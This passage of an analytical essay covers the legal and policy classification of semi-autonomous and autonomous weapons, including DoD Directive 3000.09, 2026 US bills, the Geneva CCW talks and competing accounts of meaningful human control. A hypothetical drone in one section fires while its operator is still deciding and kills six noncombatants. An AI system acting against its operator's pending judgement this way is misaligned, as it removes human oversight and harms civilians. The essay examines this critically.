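But the rule applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", not to ministries deciding what to buy. Commanders can feasibly choose only from the weapons they have. At the conference that drafted the treaty, states settled their disputes over this rule by adopting the wording that placed lighter duties on attackers, so they can hardly have agreed to a general duty to buy the most controllable weapon available.

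The reply is convincing about procurement, but it does not settle which weapon a commander should fire. If a battery has both fire-and-forget missiles and missiles with an abort command, its commander needs a good reason to send the first kind into a crowded lane. Jamming or the need to save the other missiles for a later attack might be good reasons. The law gives navies an awkward incentive to buy only fire-and-forget missiles, because they then never have to make this choice, although they may have to forgo some attacks.

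### Legal review when the software changes

Article 36 of the treaty requires states studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so an anti-ship missile with no abort command could pass for use on the open sea. A later attack with an approved weapon can still be unlawful.

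Learned target recognition complicates this because developers can change a weapon's behavior without changing its hardware. The ICRC says that a state must carry out a new review if a change, including one from machine learning, affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets.

Retraining a model to find more targets can also make it flag more civilian objects. Suppose developers retrain the model from the earlier example, which searched for rocket launchers in a district full of civilian trucks. It now finds 95 per cent of the launchers instead of 90, but flags 8 per cent of the trucks instead of 5. It will flag about 80 trucks instead of 50, and the share of its detections that are correct will fall from 15 to about 11 per cent. A commander who relied on a review of the old model, or on experience with it, would underestimate the danger.

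An army at war may retrain a weapon's software every few weeks, which leaves little time for a full legal review. A practical answer would be to repeat a fixed set of tests after every change and return the weapon for legal review if its errors change. The tests would have to include civilian objects common where troops will use the weapon. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep a requirement for realistic testing in their draft treaty text on autonomous weapons.

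A weapon that goes on learning after launch might no longer behave like the version reviewers approved, so no schedule of reviews would help. The ICRC considers that such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful, if its user could not foresee how it would apply force.

### Who answers for an unused abort?

An operator who knows that a missile is heading for civilians and deliberately does not use a working abort command is in much the same legal position as someone who aims at civilians. Sassòli and Quintin regard this failure to abort as a deliberate violation of the ban on attacking civilians. A commander who orders the operator not to abort could also be responsible.

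It is much harder to hold an individual responsible for failing to notice. The operator may have been watching three other missiles, or trusted a "warship" label. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that international criminal law generally requires intent, and an overloaded operator did not intend to hit a tanker. The state may still have breached its duty to take precautions, for instance by giving one person too many missiles to check.

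When no abort was possible, investigators have to look at the decisions made before launch. They can ask what the commander knew about the target and the seeker, whether another weapon was available, and who set the limits on time and area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. He also criticises the draft treaty text for assigning no responsibility to the companies that build such systems.

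Some lawyers reply that existing law already makes the people who deploy a weapon responsible for what it does. That argument is strongest when the harm was foreseeable, as at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and weaker when a weapon fails in a way that neither its tests nor its earlier use had revealed.

Evidence is another difficulty. Sassòli and Quintin note that remotely piloted drones record what their cameras capture, which makes it easier to punish violations. The recording from Shaddadi could show when the motorcycle appeared and how quickly the crew reacted. A drone that flies without a link and destroys itself on impact may leave no such recording, so an investigator might not be able to tell what its software had recognised, or whether a person watching would have had any reason to stop it.

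## How do governments separate semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons?

Every new American weapon needs a legal review. Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of senior Pentagon officials, but semi-autonomous weapons do not. The missile in the shipping lane is close to the line between the two types, because a commander picks the frigate and the missile's software must then find it among other ships.

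The distinction comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons. Under its definition, a semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" certain targets. These can be single objects or "specific target groups", but in either case they must first be "selected by an operator".

### "Intended to only engage"

The word "intended" makes a weapon's class depend on its purpose, so a semi-autonomous missile that hits a tanker by mistake is still semi-autonomous. This is partly sensible, since any homing missile can hit the wrong target, and a definition based on results would classify all of them as autonomous.

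But intentions are easier to change than hardware. Just Security points out that some weapons could already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of the doctrine and policy governing their use. To guard against this, the directive generally requires senior approval for a weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode, and it bars commanders from modifying a weapon, or using it differently, to avoid that requirement. Neither rule helps much if a weapon's software would let it attack any ship it finds but nobody has described that ability as a mode.

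### "Specific target groups"

The 2012 edition of the directive used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it. The 2023 edition defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or flotilla, and excludes types of target, such as one model of tank. The commander can therefore send a semi-autonomous missile against "those two warships", but not against "any warship of that class in the lane".

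A group of targets can break up before the weapons arrive. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have since scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the aircraft saw it, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. Any other tank in that area might look like the ones the brigade selected.

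An article in Just Security calls for the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a target group must be. One possible rule is that the selection lapses once the group has spread out so much that the drones can no longer distinguish its members from other vehicles. The drones would then have to abandon the attack unless a person made a new decision.

### "Selected by an operator"

In the Department of Defense directive, an operator is a person. The meaning of target selection is less clear, and the two editions define it differently. The 2012 edition defines it as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, which sounds like a decision. The 2023 edition defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement, which sounds more like something a weapon's seeker does.

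Both editions also let a semi-autonomous weapon identify potential targets by itself, provided an operator keeps control over the decision to select them. The directive therefore permits a seeker to compare five ships and identify one as the frigate, but this is also close to the 2023 definition of selection. The drafters probably did not mean to change anything here, but the definition should be less ambiguous because the whole classification depends on it.

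The definition also doesn't limit how long before impact the operator may select the target. A selection made two hours before impact counts as much as one made two minutes before, although the directive's separate limits on time and area may end the attack if it takes too long.

### How homing missiles enter the semi-autonomous class

The directive expressly classes fire-and-forget missiles and those that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker finds only the selected targets.

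Tactics that maximise the probability of the seeker finding only the chosen target may not make that probability high. To use invented figures, the best possible tactics might put the frigate alone in front of the seeker in 99 of 100 launches on an empty sea, but in only 60 of 100 in the shipping lane. Both crews have maximised the probability, so the missile is semi-autonomous in both places, even though its software has to tell the frigate from something else in 40 of the 100 launches in the lane.

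On a stricter reading, the missile arguably does not fit this clause if a navy expects the software to distinguish the frigate from the tankers, because the navy is then relying on recognition as well as tactics. The missile could still qualify under another clause, which allows "terminal guidance to home in on selected targets" and sets no limit on how many other objects may be nearby.

### Which review does the missile avoid?

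Before development, the senior review involves the Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", which in the shipping lane would mean the tankers and the ferry.

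A semi-autonomous weapon does not need this review by officials outside the service that wants the weapon. It still needs realistic testing, a legal review and controls that trained operators can understand, and it must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

It therefore matters who classifies a weapon. The directive calls for a written record that a weapon is exempt. A working group can advise on whether the weapon needs the review, but only if a military service or another defence agency asks, and a service that is confident its missile is semi-autonomous has no obvious reason to do so.

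Outsiders can't easily check these decisions. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. It also noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

The 2023 edition kept the basic classes and made several changes around them, besides dropping the rule on lost communications.

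| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, not a type of target |
| Target selection | Determining that a target is to be engaged | Identifying a target for engagement |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed platforms and installations, if they do not select people as targets | Also those protecting remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles; equipment targets only |
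| Changes to an approved autonomous weapon | More testing | More testing, and a new senior review if the changes are substantial |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause, though legal review remains a duty elsewhere in the directive |

The rule on changes matters for weapons that use a trained model to recognize targets, because developers may retrain the model many times. If they substantially change the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon, the senior officials may have to approve it again. A semi-autonomous missile with the same new model needs more testing, but not their approval.

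### Gubrud's objection

In 2015 the physicist Mark Gubrud argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that some weapons classed as semi-autonomous actually choose among objects themselves. One of his examples was LRASM, which locates and identifies its target on its own. He reasoned that if the software determines which of several ships the missile will hit, then the software is selecting a target, whatever the commander intended.

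The usual reply to Gubrud is that a person has already chosen the target and the seeker only finds it among other ships, which is different from deciding that it should be attacked. On this view, a missile that hits a tanker instead has failed to carry out a human decision, much as it might with a broken fin, so Gubrud has described a possible error rather than an autonomous weapon.

Suppose the seeker finds five ships in the lane: the frigate, two tankers, a container ship and the ferry. The commander wanted the frigate, and the software has a description that fits only that ship. The reply is convincing in this case because a person determined the correct target, even though the software may make a mistake.

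If one tanker were replaced with a second frigate of the same class, that frigate might belong to a neutral state, because shipyards export the same design to several navies. If the software's description fits both frigates equally well, nothing the commander decided determines which one the missile hits. In effect, the commander has chosen a class of ship within an area, which the 2023 definition does not allow for a semi-autonomous weapon. The missile may still count as semi-autonomous if the commander sincerely meant to hit one particular frigate, even though it could hit the other.

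In another version, the frigate has turned away and only merchant ships remain. A missile that attacks nothing unless it finds a match is still limited to the commander's choice of target, but one that attacks the closest match is not. The second design begins to resemble the area-searching Tomahawk of the 1980s, which Work classes as autonomous. The word "intended" does not clearly separate the two designs, since the makers of both could say they meant the missile to hit the frigate.

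So the reply is right that a homing missile need not be autonomous just because it has to pick out a ship. But it is a much weaker reason for skipping the senior review, because the dangers a reviewer would look for are the same whether the missile is labelled semi-autonomous or autonomous. These include similar ships nearby and a seeker that picks the best available match even if it is a poor one.

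The Pentagon could keep its definitions and require a review for any weapon that must distinguish its target from similar objects nearby. That would cover LRASM, but also many older homing missiles, and officials might approve them as a formality. Limiting the requirement to new weapons that use machine learning to recognize targets would be more practical, but would exclude missiles like the Exocets that hit the Atlantic Conveyor.

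### The American rules in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5 to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and then review it every year. By early December no revised directive appeared to be public.

The memorandum does not specify where to draw the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. It tells national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could justify exempting more weapons from review. But it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do that for a fire-and-forget missile in flight. The Pentagon could reply that correcting the software after a bad attack is also corrective action. That would fit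 the wording, but it would not let anyone stop the attack itself.

The military had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. It is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon, but it indicates that military planners expect to use autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon is rewriting the rules that govern them.

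A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Patriot's automatic mode does both, so the statement can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes older software like Patriot's.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that a hurried revision would weaken the safeguards. In a letter of June 12, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) sent the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, six questions and asked for answers within two weeks:

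- How will the new directive prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI targeting advice from causing friendly fire?
- Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its access to allies' bases and airspace?
- How will it balance rapid adoption against the risk that an adversary manipulates a weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians?
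- What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
- How often does the Pentagon brief allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory?
- Which staff are responsible for limiting civilian harm from these systems?

These questions are useful, and several also cover semi-autonomous weapons, but none is about how the Pentagon decides which class a weapon belongs to.

### A bill that would move the line

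Senator Adam Schiff's bill S. 4697, introduced on June 8, would put much of the directive into law with some changes. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, while the directive uses "select and engage". With "or", a fire-and-forget missile could count as autonomous simply because it attacks without further human help.

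The bill also exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it lacks the "capability" to function as an autonomous one. Under the directive, the exemption depends on whether the weapon has a mode in which its makers intend it to operate autonomously. The directive lists lock-on-after-launch missiles as semi-autonomous, but the bill does not.

These changes largely answer Gubrud's criticism. The bill covers only weapons that use AI in targeting, so LRASM would probably need a review if it uses AI to engage its targets, as might nearly every other homing missile with AI. It is unclear whether Schiff intended this, because the bill still defines semi-autonomous weapons by intention, and a missile could fit the definitions of both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Unless Congress clarified the definitions, the Pentagon could choose the reading it preferred.

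The bill would also restore a version of the 2012 rule on lost communications and make the Pentagon record how each covered weapon selects its targets. It would allow tests to examine whether operators have enough time to reject the software's recommendations, but would not require this.

Congress has given more attention to a proposal by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill based largely on it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill would write the directive's existing review into law and require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. A fire-and-forget missile could hardly meet those requirements after launch, so the final law's effect would depend heavily on which weapons it covers.

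The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would have the department's testing office, DOT&E, check that they work. The Pentagon had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The House's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It passed on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. At that point, Democrats were blocking debate on the Senate's bill because of military action against Iran and the level of spending, not autonomous weapons.

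### The Red Cross and British approaches

The Red Cross definition depends on whether the user knows what a weapon will hit, and when and where. The missile sent at the frigate on an empty sea is therefore not autonomous by this definition. That is harder to say in the lane, and harder still if there are two identical frigates, because the commander no longer knows which ship the missile will hit. The missile's class could thus depend on where a crew fires it. That would be awkward for officials who have to classify a weapon years before anyone uses it, but useful to a commander assessing a particular attack.

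Britain has avoided officially separating semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which allows machines to choose targets in some circumstances. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee argued in *Proceed with Caution* that the government needed a working definition of autonomous weapons to make sound policy on them. The government declined to adopt one. The defence ministry had said a narrow definition could soon be out of date and might hinder international talks.

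The British approach avoids arguments about whether LRASM is semi-autonomous or autonomous. It also leaves much more to officials' judgement, since "context-appropriate" could mean live video for one missile and a careful decision before launch for another. Parliament would struggle to show that a particular weapon had broken the policy.

### What the Geneva talks agreed in September

States have been discussing international rules in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

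A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems), spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (December 2025) characterised an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Like Schiff's bill, the draft looks at what the weapon can do, but it requires all three functions, not just one. A missile that only finds a ship its commander has selected would therefore probably fall outside it. The missile's status in international law would then also depend on the old dispute about what counts as selecting.

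The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But at the insistence of Russia, the United States and others, the experts weakened earlier drafts by removing references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to how states design and develop weapons.

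Those deletions matter for override because a rule about design could require a missile to have an abort command before anyone buys it, while a rule that covers only use applies when the missile is already in the arsenal. Neither Human Rights Watch nor Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* mentions any requirement that a person be able to deactivate a weapon after launch. The Reuters article reports that Washington wanted flexibility in the passages on human judgement.

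According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said the references to control and judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. Under that interpretation, the commander's decision at launch could be enough, and a missile with no data link could satisfy the text.

### The November decision

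The convention's review conference ended early on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reported. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

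Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules and that opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the ICRC. This number is higher partly because states can vote for an instrument without agreeing that it should bind them.

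Supporters want the rules soon because armies already use weapons with autonomous functions. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and to limit the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots would also ban any that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Neither proposal would necessarily affect an anti-ship missile, which targets a vessel and may behave quite predictably on the open sea.

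The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines. They have a reasonable case, since the law of war already covers these weapons and a government can revise its own policy faster than 128 states can amend a treaty. But a government can loosen its policy just as quickly. In 2023, the United States removed the explicit rule on lost communications from its directive without any other country having a say.

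The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The experts can recommend one by 2028, but its opponents will still be able to block it.

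## Do these weapons remain under meaningful human control?

A weapon can be classed as semi-autonomous even if nobody can stop it once it is in the air, so its class does not show whether people have enough control over it. Sufficient control is usually called *meaningful human control*, but supporters of the concept disagree about what it requires. Fire-and-forget missiles meet some definitions and could never meet others.

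### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. But its defence ministry said in a 2011 note that letting a drone fire based on its own sensors was "only a small technical step" and could be legal. Article 36 replied that the promise meant little until the government defined control, because even a fully autonomous weapon has someone who sets limits on its mission.

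The group proposed three requirements for each attack. The people planning and carrying it out must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's effects. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. None of these requirements includes the ability to stop the weapon after launch.

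The phrase "meaningful human control" soon spread, although nobody had defined it precisely. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) called the idea "intuitively appealing" despite this, and examined its strengths and weaknesses as a way of framing the debate. By April 2018, virtually all states at the Geneva talks agreed that humans must keep control over the use of force, according to Human Rights Watch (2018). Some added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to stress that the control should not be illusory. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* says the consensus extends only to the principle that humans stay responsible for decisions to use lethal force.

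The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of the Pentagon's directive. Its 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, argues that what matters is whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. People can finish exercising judgement before launch, whereas "control" suggests that they can still direct the weapon afterwards. The appropriate level can also vary from case to case, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a campaigners' newsletter, noted at the time. This flexibility suits a military with many kinds of weapon, but it also makes it hard for any of them to fail the standard.

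Article 36 cared less about the wording. It listed "appropriate" and "human judgement" among the terms for the same or a similar idea, according to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015). The UN experts have since adopted "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). This phrase includes each side's preferred word but does not resolve their disagreement.

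### Control as the power to intervene

Most accounts of meaningful human control share two premises, which Roff and Moyes set out for delegates in Geneva in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The first is that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses "fire" when prompted by a computer, without understanding what is happening, does not have enough control. Horowitz and Scharre imagine someone in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. Everyone agrees on that person's lack of meaningful control, though not on what is missing.

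On the *intervention account*, the missing element is the power to respond to events. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers, stated this account most clearly in 2014. It said that a commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to anything that has changed since planning. They must also have time to deliberate about the target and the harm an attack might do, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack.

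The argument is that the situation can change between the decision to attack and the impact, and that a person who cannot respond to the change no longer controls the outcome. The legal duty to cancel an attack gives this argument some support, but it applies only to people who can still act.

Other definitions require less, or divide control into degrees. The philosopher Peter Asaro requires a human to take a "near-time decision" to start each attack, which a missile with no data link could satisfy if its flight were short. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), written for ICRAC, sets out levels of control. Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) adapts five levels from Sharkey's earlier work. At the highest level, people deliberate about a specific target before attacking it. At the next three, in descending order, they choose a target from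 a list, approve the software's choice, or have a limited time to veto it. At the lowest level, they have no part in the attack.

### Control as an informed decision to launch

Horowitz and Scharre think the person with the light bulb lacks information, not an abort button. On their *launch account*, control has three components:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
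- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to use it properly.

A fire-and-forget missile can meet all three, because a trained crew understands how it will behave and where it is likely to fail.

Their main premise is that a definition of meaningful human control has to fit the way armies already fight. Commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. They argue that requiring such a view would set a standard almost no one has ever met in war, so it cannot show what is new about autonomy.

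Other writers see the last operator as only the most visible of the people involved in the decision. Merel Ekelhof argued in 2019 that several people exercise control at different stages of targeting, and Bode and Watts draw on her argument. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites a breakdown of the process into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself.

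Horowitz and Scharre object that a requirement to abort or retarget a weapon after launch lacks "feasibility and precedent in warfare". This is overstated, because crews could already redirect Tomahawks and wire-guided torpedoes. But the objection does hold against requiring every weapon to have an abort command.

The comparison with older projectiles is also limited because a stone from a sling lands within seconds, while a Tomahawk may fly for nearly two hours. A judgement that was sound at launch therefore has much longer to go out of date. In a statement to the Geneva meeting that year, their think tank described how people control existing weapons but, more cautiously, took no position on whether states should adopt the concept of meaningful human control (CNAS, 2015).

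### Control as responding to human reasons

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone under a powerful drug fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which a commander acts, and from this they derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

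*Tracking* means that the weapon's behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons and with the facts that bear on them. The test is to ask what would happen if the facts were different, an idea taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system tracks the presence of children only if it would register them when they are there and not when they are absent.

A good record is not enough to show that a seeker recognizes targets by the right features. In one experiment, software learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A seeker tested only on warships far from other traffic might also succeed for the wrong reason.

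*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. If programmers know the seeker's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the seeker, nobody meets both requirements. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the purpose of such conditions as avoiding these *responsibility gaps*.

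Neither condition requires a datalink. Engineers can also improve tracking by changing the weapon's surroundings. For example, a city might give driverless cars a separate lane because the cars cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, a navy might fire only where there are no merchant ships.

On this *tracking account*, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have it under meaningful human control, because the weapon is doing what the commander wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this surprising consequence. On their account, control is necessary but not sufficient for an attack to be acceptable. The account is also hard to apply, because people must separately decide which reasons are relevant and how reliably the weapon must respond to them.

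### Four weapons under the three accounts

Suppose three of the four weapons are heading for the frigate in the shipping lane, and the fourth is a small drone whose pilot marked a military truck just before jamming cut the link.

| Weapon | Intervention account | Launch account | Tracking account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile with no link | Fails | Passes on an empty sea; doubtful in the lane | Passes on an empty sea if the commander understands the seeker; probably fails in the lane |
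| Missile that can be retargeted but not watched | Fails unless someone else is watching the target area | Passes if the choice of each new target is as well informed as the first | Responds to reports that reach the controller, but not to the seeker's mistakes |
| Wire-guided torpedo | May pass while the wire holds; fails once it breaks | Usually passes; doubtful if the crew fired on a rough estimate | Responds to the crew until the wire breaks, then only to its settings and its sonar |
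| Drone holding a marked target after jamming | Fails from the moment of jamming | Passes if the pilot identified the truck properly | Follows the truck but ignores new reasons to spare it |

The accounts differ most clearly on the missile with no link. It fails ICRAC's standard even when nothing else is on the sea for a hundred kilometres, which seems too strict because a person would have hardly anything to react to. The standard seems much more sensible in a shipping lane. The launch account also becomes more demanding there, because anyone who understands the seeker knows that it might home on a tanker, so a properly informed commander may have to hold fire.

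Adding a link for new coordinates does not always improve human control, and on the launch account it can weaken that control. A commander may have studied the frigate for a day before launch but have only six minutes to choose the second warship, so the second decision may not be well informed. On the tracking account the link clearly helps in one respect, because the missile can now respond to the report about the ferry, though it still cannot respond to a seeker error that nobody sees.

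The wire-guided torpedo comes closest to satisfying the intervention account. Its crew have several minutes to steer it by wire, but they also need to know which ship its sonar is following. If the wire breaks, they can no longer steer it, and the torpedo no longer comes close to satisfying the account.

Van Diggelen and colleagues would probably not say that a guided torpedo makes a moral decision when it hits its target, because people made that decision before it left the submarine. This is convincing when the torpedo hits the ship those people chose. Van Diggelen and colleagues are less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a type of ship by its sound, and they describe a spectrum between carrying out a decision and making one. A torpedo that loses its guidance wire among several similar ships has moved some way towards making a decision, even though its software is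 the same.

Control depends on more than the ability to intervene, as the drone shows. By that test alone, the drone fails just as the missile with no link does. But if the drone locked on from 500 metres, its pilot was looking at the truck about 18 seconds before impact, while the missile's commander chose the frigate 12 minutes before impact, 40 times as long. That leaves much less time for anything to happen near the truck.

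Under the launch account, the pilot's fresh view of the target counts towards control, but nothing that happens afterwards does. If a school bus then stops beside the truck, the pilot's decision was still informed, and the drone still hits. Under the tracking account this is a failure, because the drone would behave the same way with or without the bus. Whether that is enough to deny that the drone is under control depends on how likely such a change is. Eighteen seconds without supervision may be tolerable on an evacuated stretch of front but may not be on a city street. The case for control is weaker still if the drone flies for an hour to find a vehicle it can recognise only from photographs.

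### A drone that fires while its operator deliberates

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco imagines a Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area. It predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and prompts its operators to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deciding whether to approve it. The drone fires with one second left and kills six noncombatants.

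The drone's software requested approval but proceeded if the operator did not respond. The operator therefore apparently had only a veto, even though the screen presented it as approval control. The deadline made this worse. A vehicle about to drive in among houses is a reason both to hurry and to take care, but the software accounted only for the need to hurry.

Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful human control. She would also examine the developers who set the limits on the drone's behaviour and the planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas. She is right that the crucial decision came earlier, when someone chose what the drone should do if it received no answer. But the operator's role still matters, because the six people would have survived that attack if the drone had waited for the operator's approval.

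On the intervention account, this drone was not under meaningful human control because the operator did not have enough time to intervene. The tracking account leads to the same conclusion, because the operator's hesitation made no difference to what the drone did. The launch account is harder to apply. Nobody made an informed decision to attack this vehicle, but a defender could say that the planner made the relevant decision by activating the drone. Horowitz and Scharre accept that kind of reasoning for air defences, where people decide when to switch the system on and then supervise it. If the same reasoning applies to a drone hunting vehicles, the launch account permits far more than a fire-and-forget missile aimed at a known ship.

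Trabucco objects to all three of Article 36's requirements. She argues that the law already requires adequate information, that insisting on a positive action for each attack removes the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that accountability comes after the attack, so it cannot affect what the weapon does.

The drawback raised in the second objection is real, but it does not show that speed is worth the extra mistakes. In her own scenario, a slower drone would have done better. The third objection overlooks how accountability affects people before an attack, an effect shown in the flight simulation Cummings described. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar reply about tracing. They say it should produce people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as someone to blame for it.

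Trabucco's most useful point may be that the wording on a screen can influence the operator's decision. An operator who reads that a target is 95 per cent likely to be an enemy may respond differently if the screen instead warns of a one-in-twenty chance that it is not. Both messages give the same probability, so the designers who choose between them share in the decision even when the operator presses the button.

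### Does control turn the operator into a scapegoat?

Under a rule that someone must be in control, a person may be blamed without having had any control. Van Diggelen and colleagues use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for this, the *moral crumple zone*. The human nearest to a badly designed system absorbs the blame and protects the designers and commanders, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator in Trabucco's scenario is an obvious candidate, and so was the Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for not aborting an interceptor.

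Defenders of meaningful control can reply that this objection applies to fake control. Roff and Moyes wrote their second premise to exclude a person who presses a button without understanding why. If the operator had too little time or information, they did not have meaningful control, and investigators should look at whoever created that situation.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that an operator has a duty to check beforehand whether a system will allow the right action when it is needed, and that its designers have a duty to make that check possible. If the operator could not have discovered a problem, responsibility passes back to the people who caused it. On this view, an officer who knowingly assigned four missiles to a supervisor who could check only two should answer for the unchecked ones.

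In practice, an inquiry may find it easier to blame the person at the console than to trace a fault through a manufacturer, a procurement office and several headquarters. The written rule may even make this easier, since it formally puts the operator in control. Logs of how much time each operator had and what the screen showed would make it harder to blame the operator in this way.

Moving control to the launch decision does not remove the risk either, since it may only change who becomes the scapegoat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's ability to comply with the law where it would be used, the supervision it needs, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, how well its software resists tampering, and the training of its operators.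 A general who approves all this without understanding it is hardly in a better position than an operator with three seconds left, although the general does have time to ask questions or refuse.

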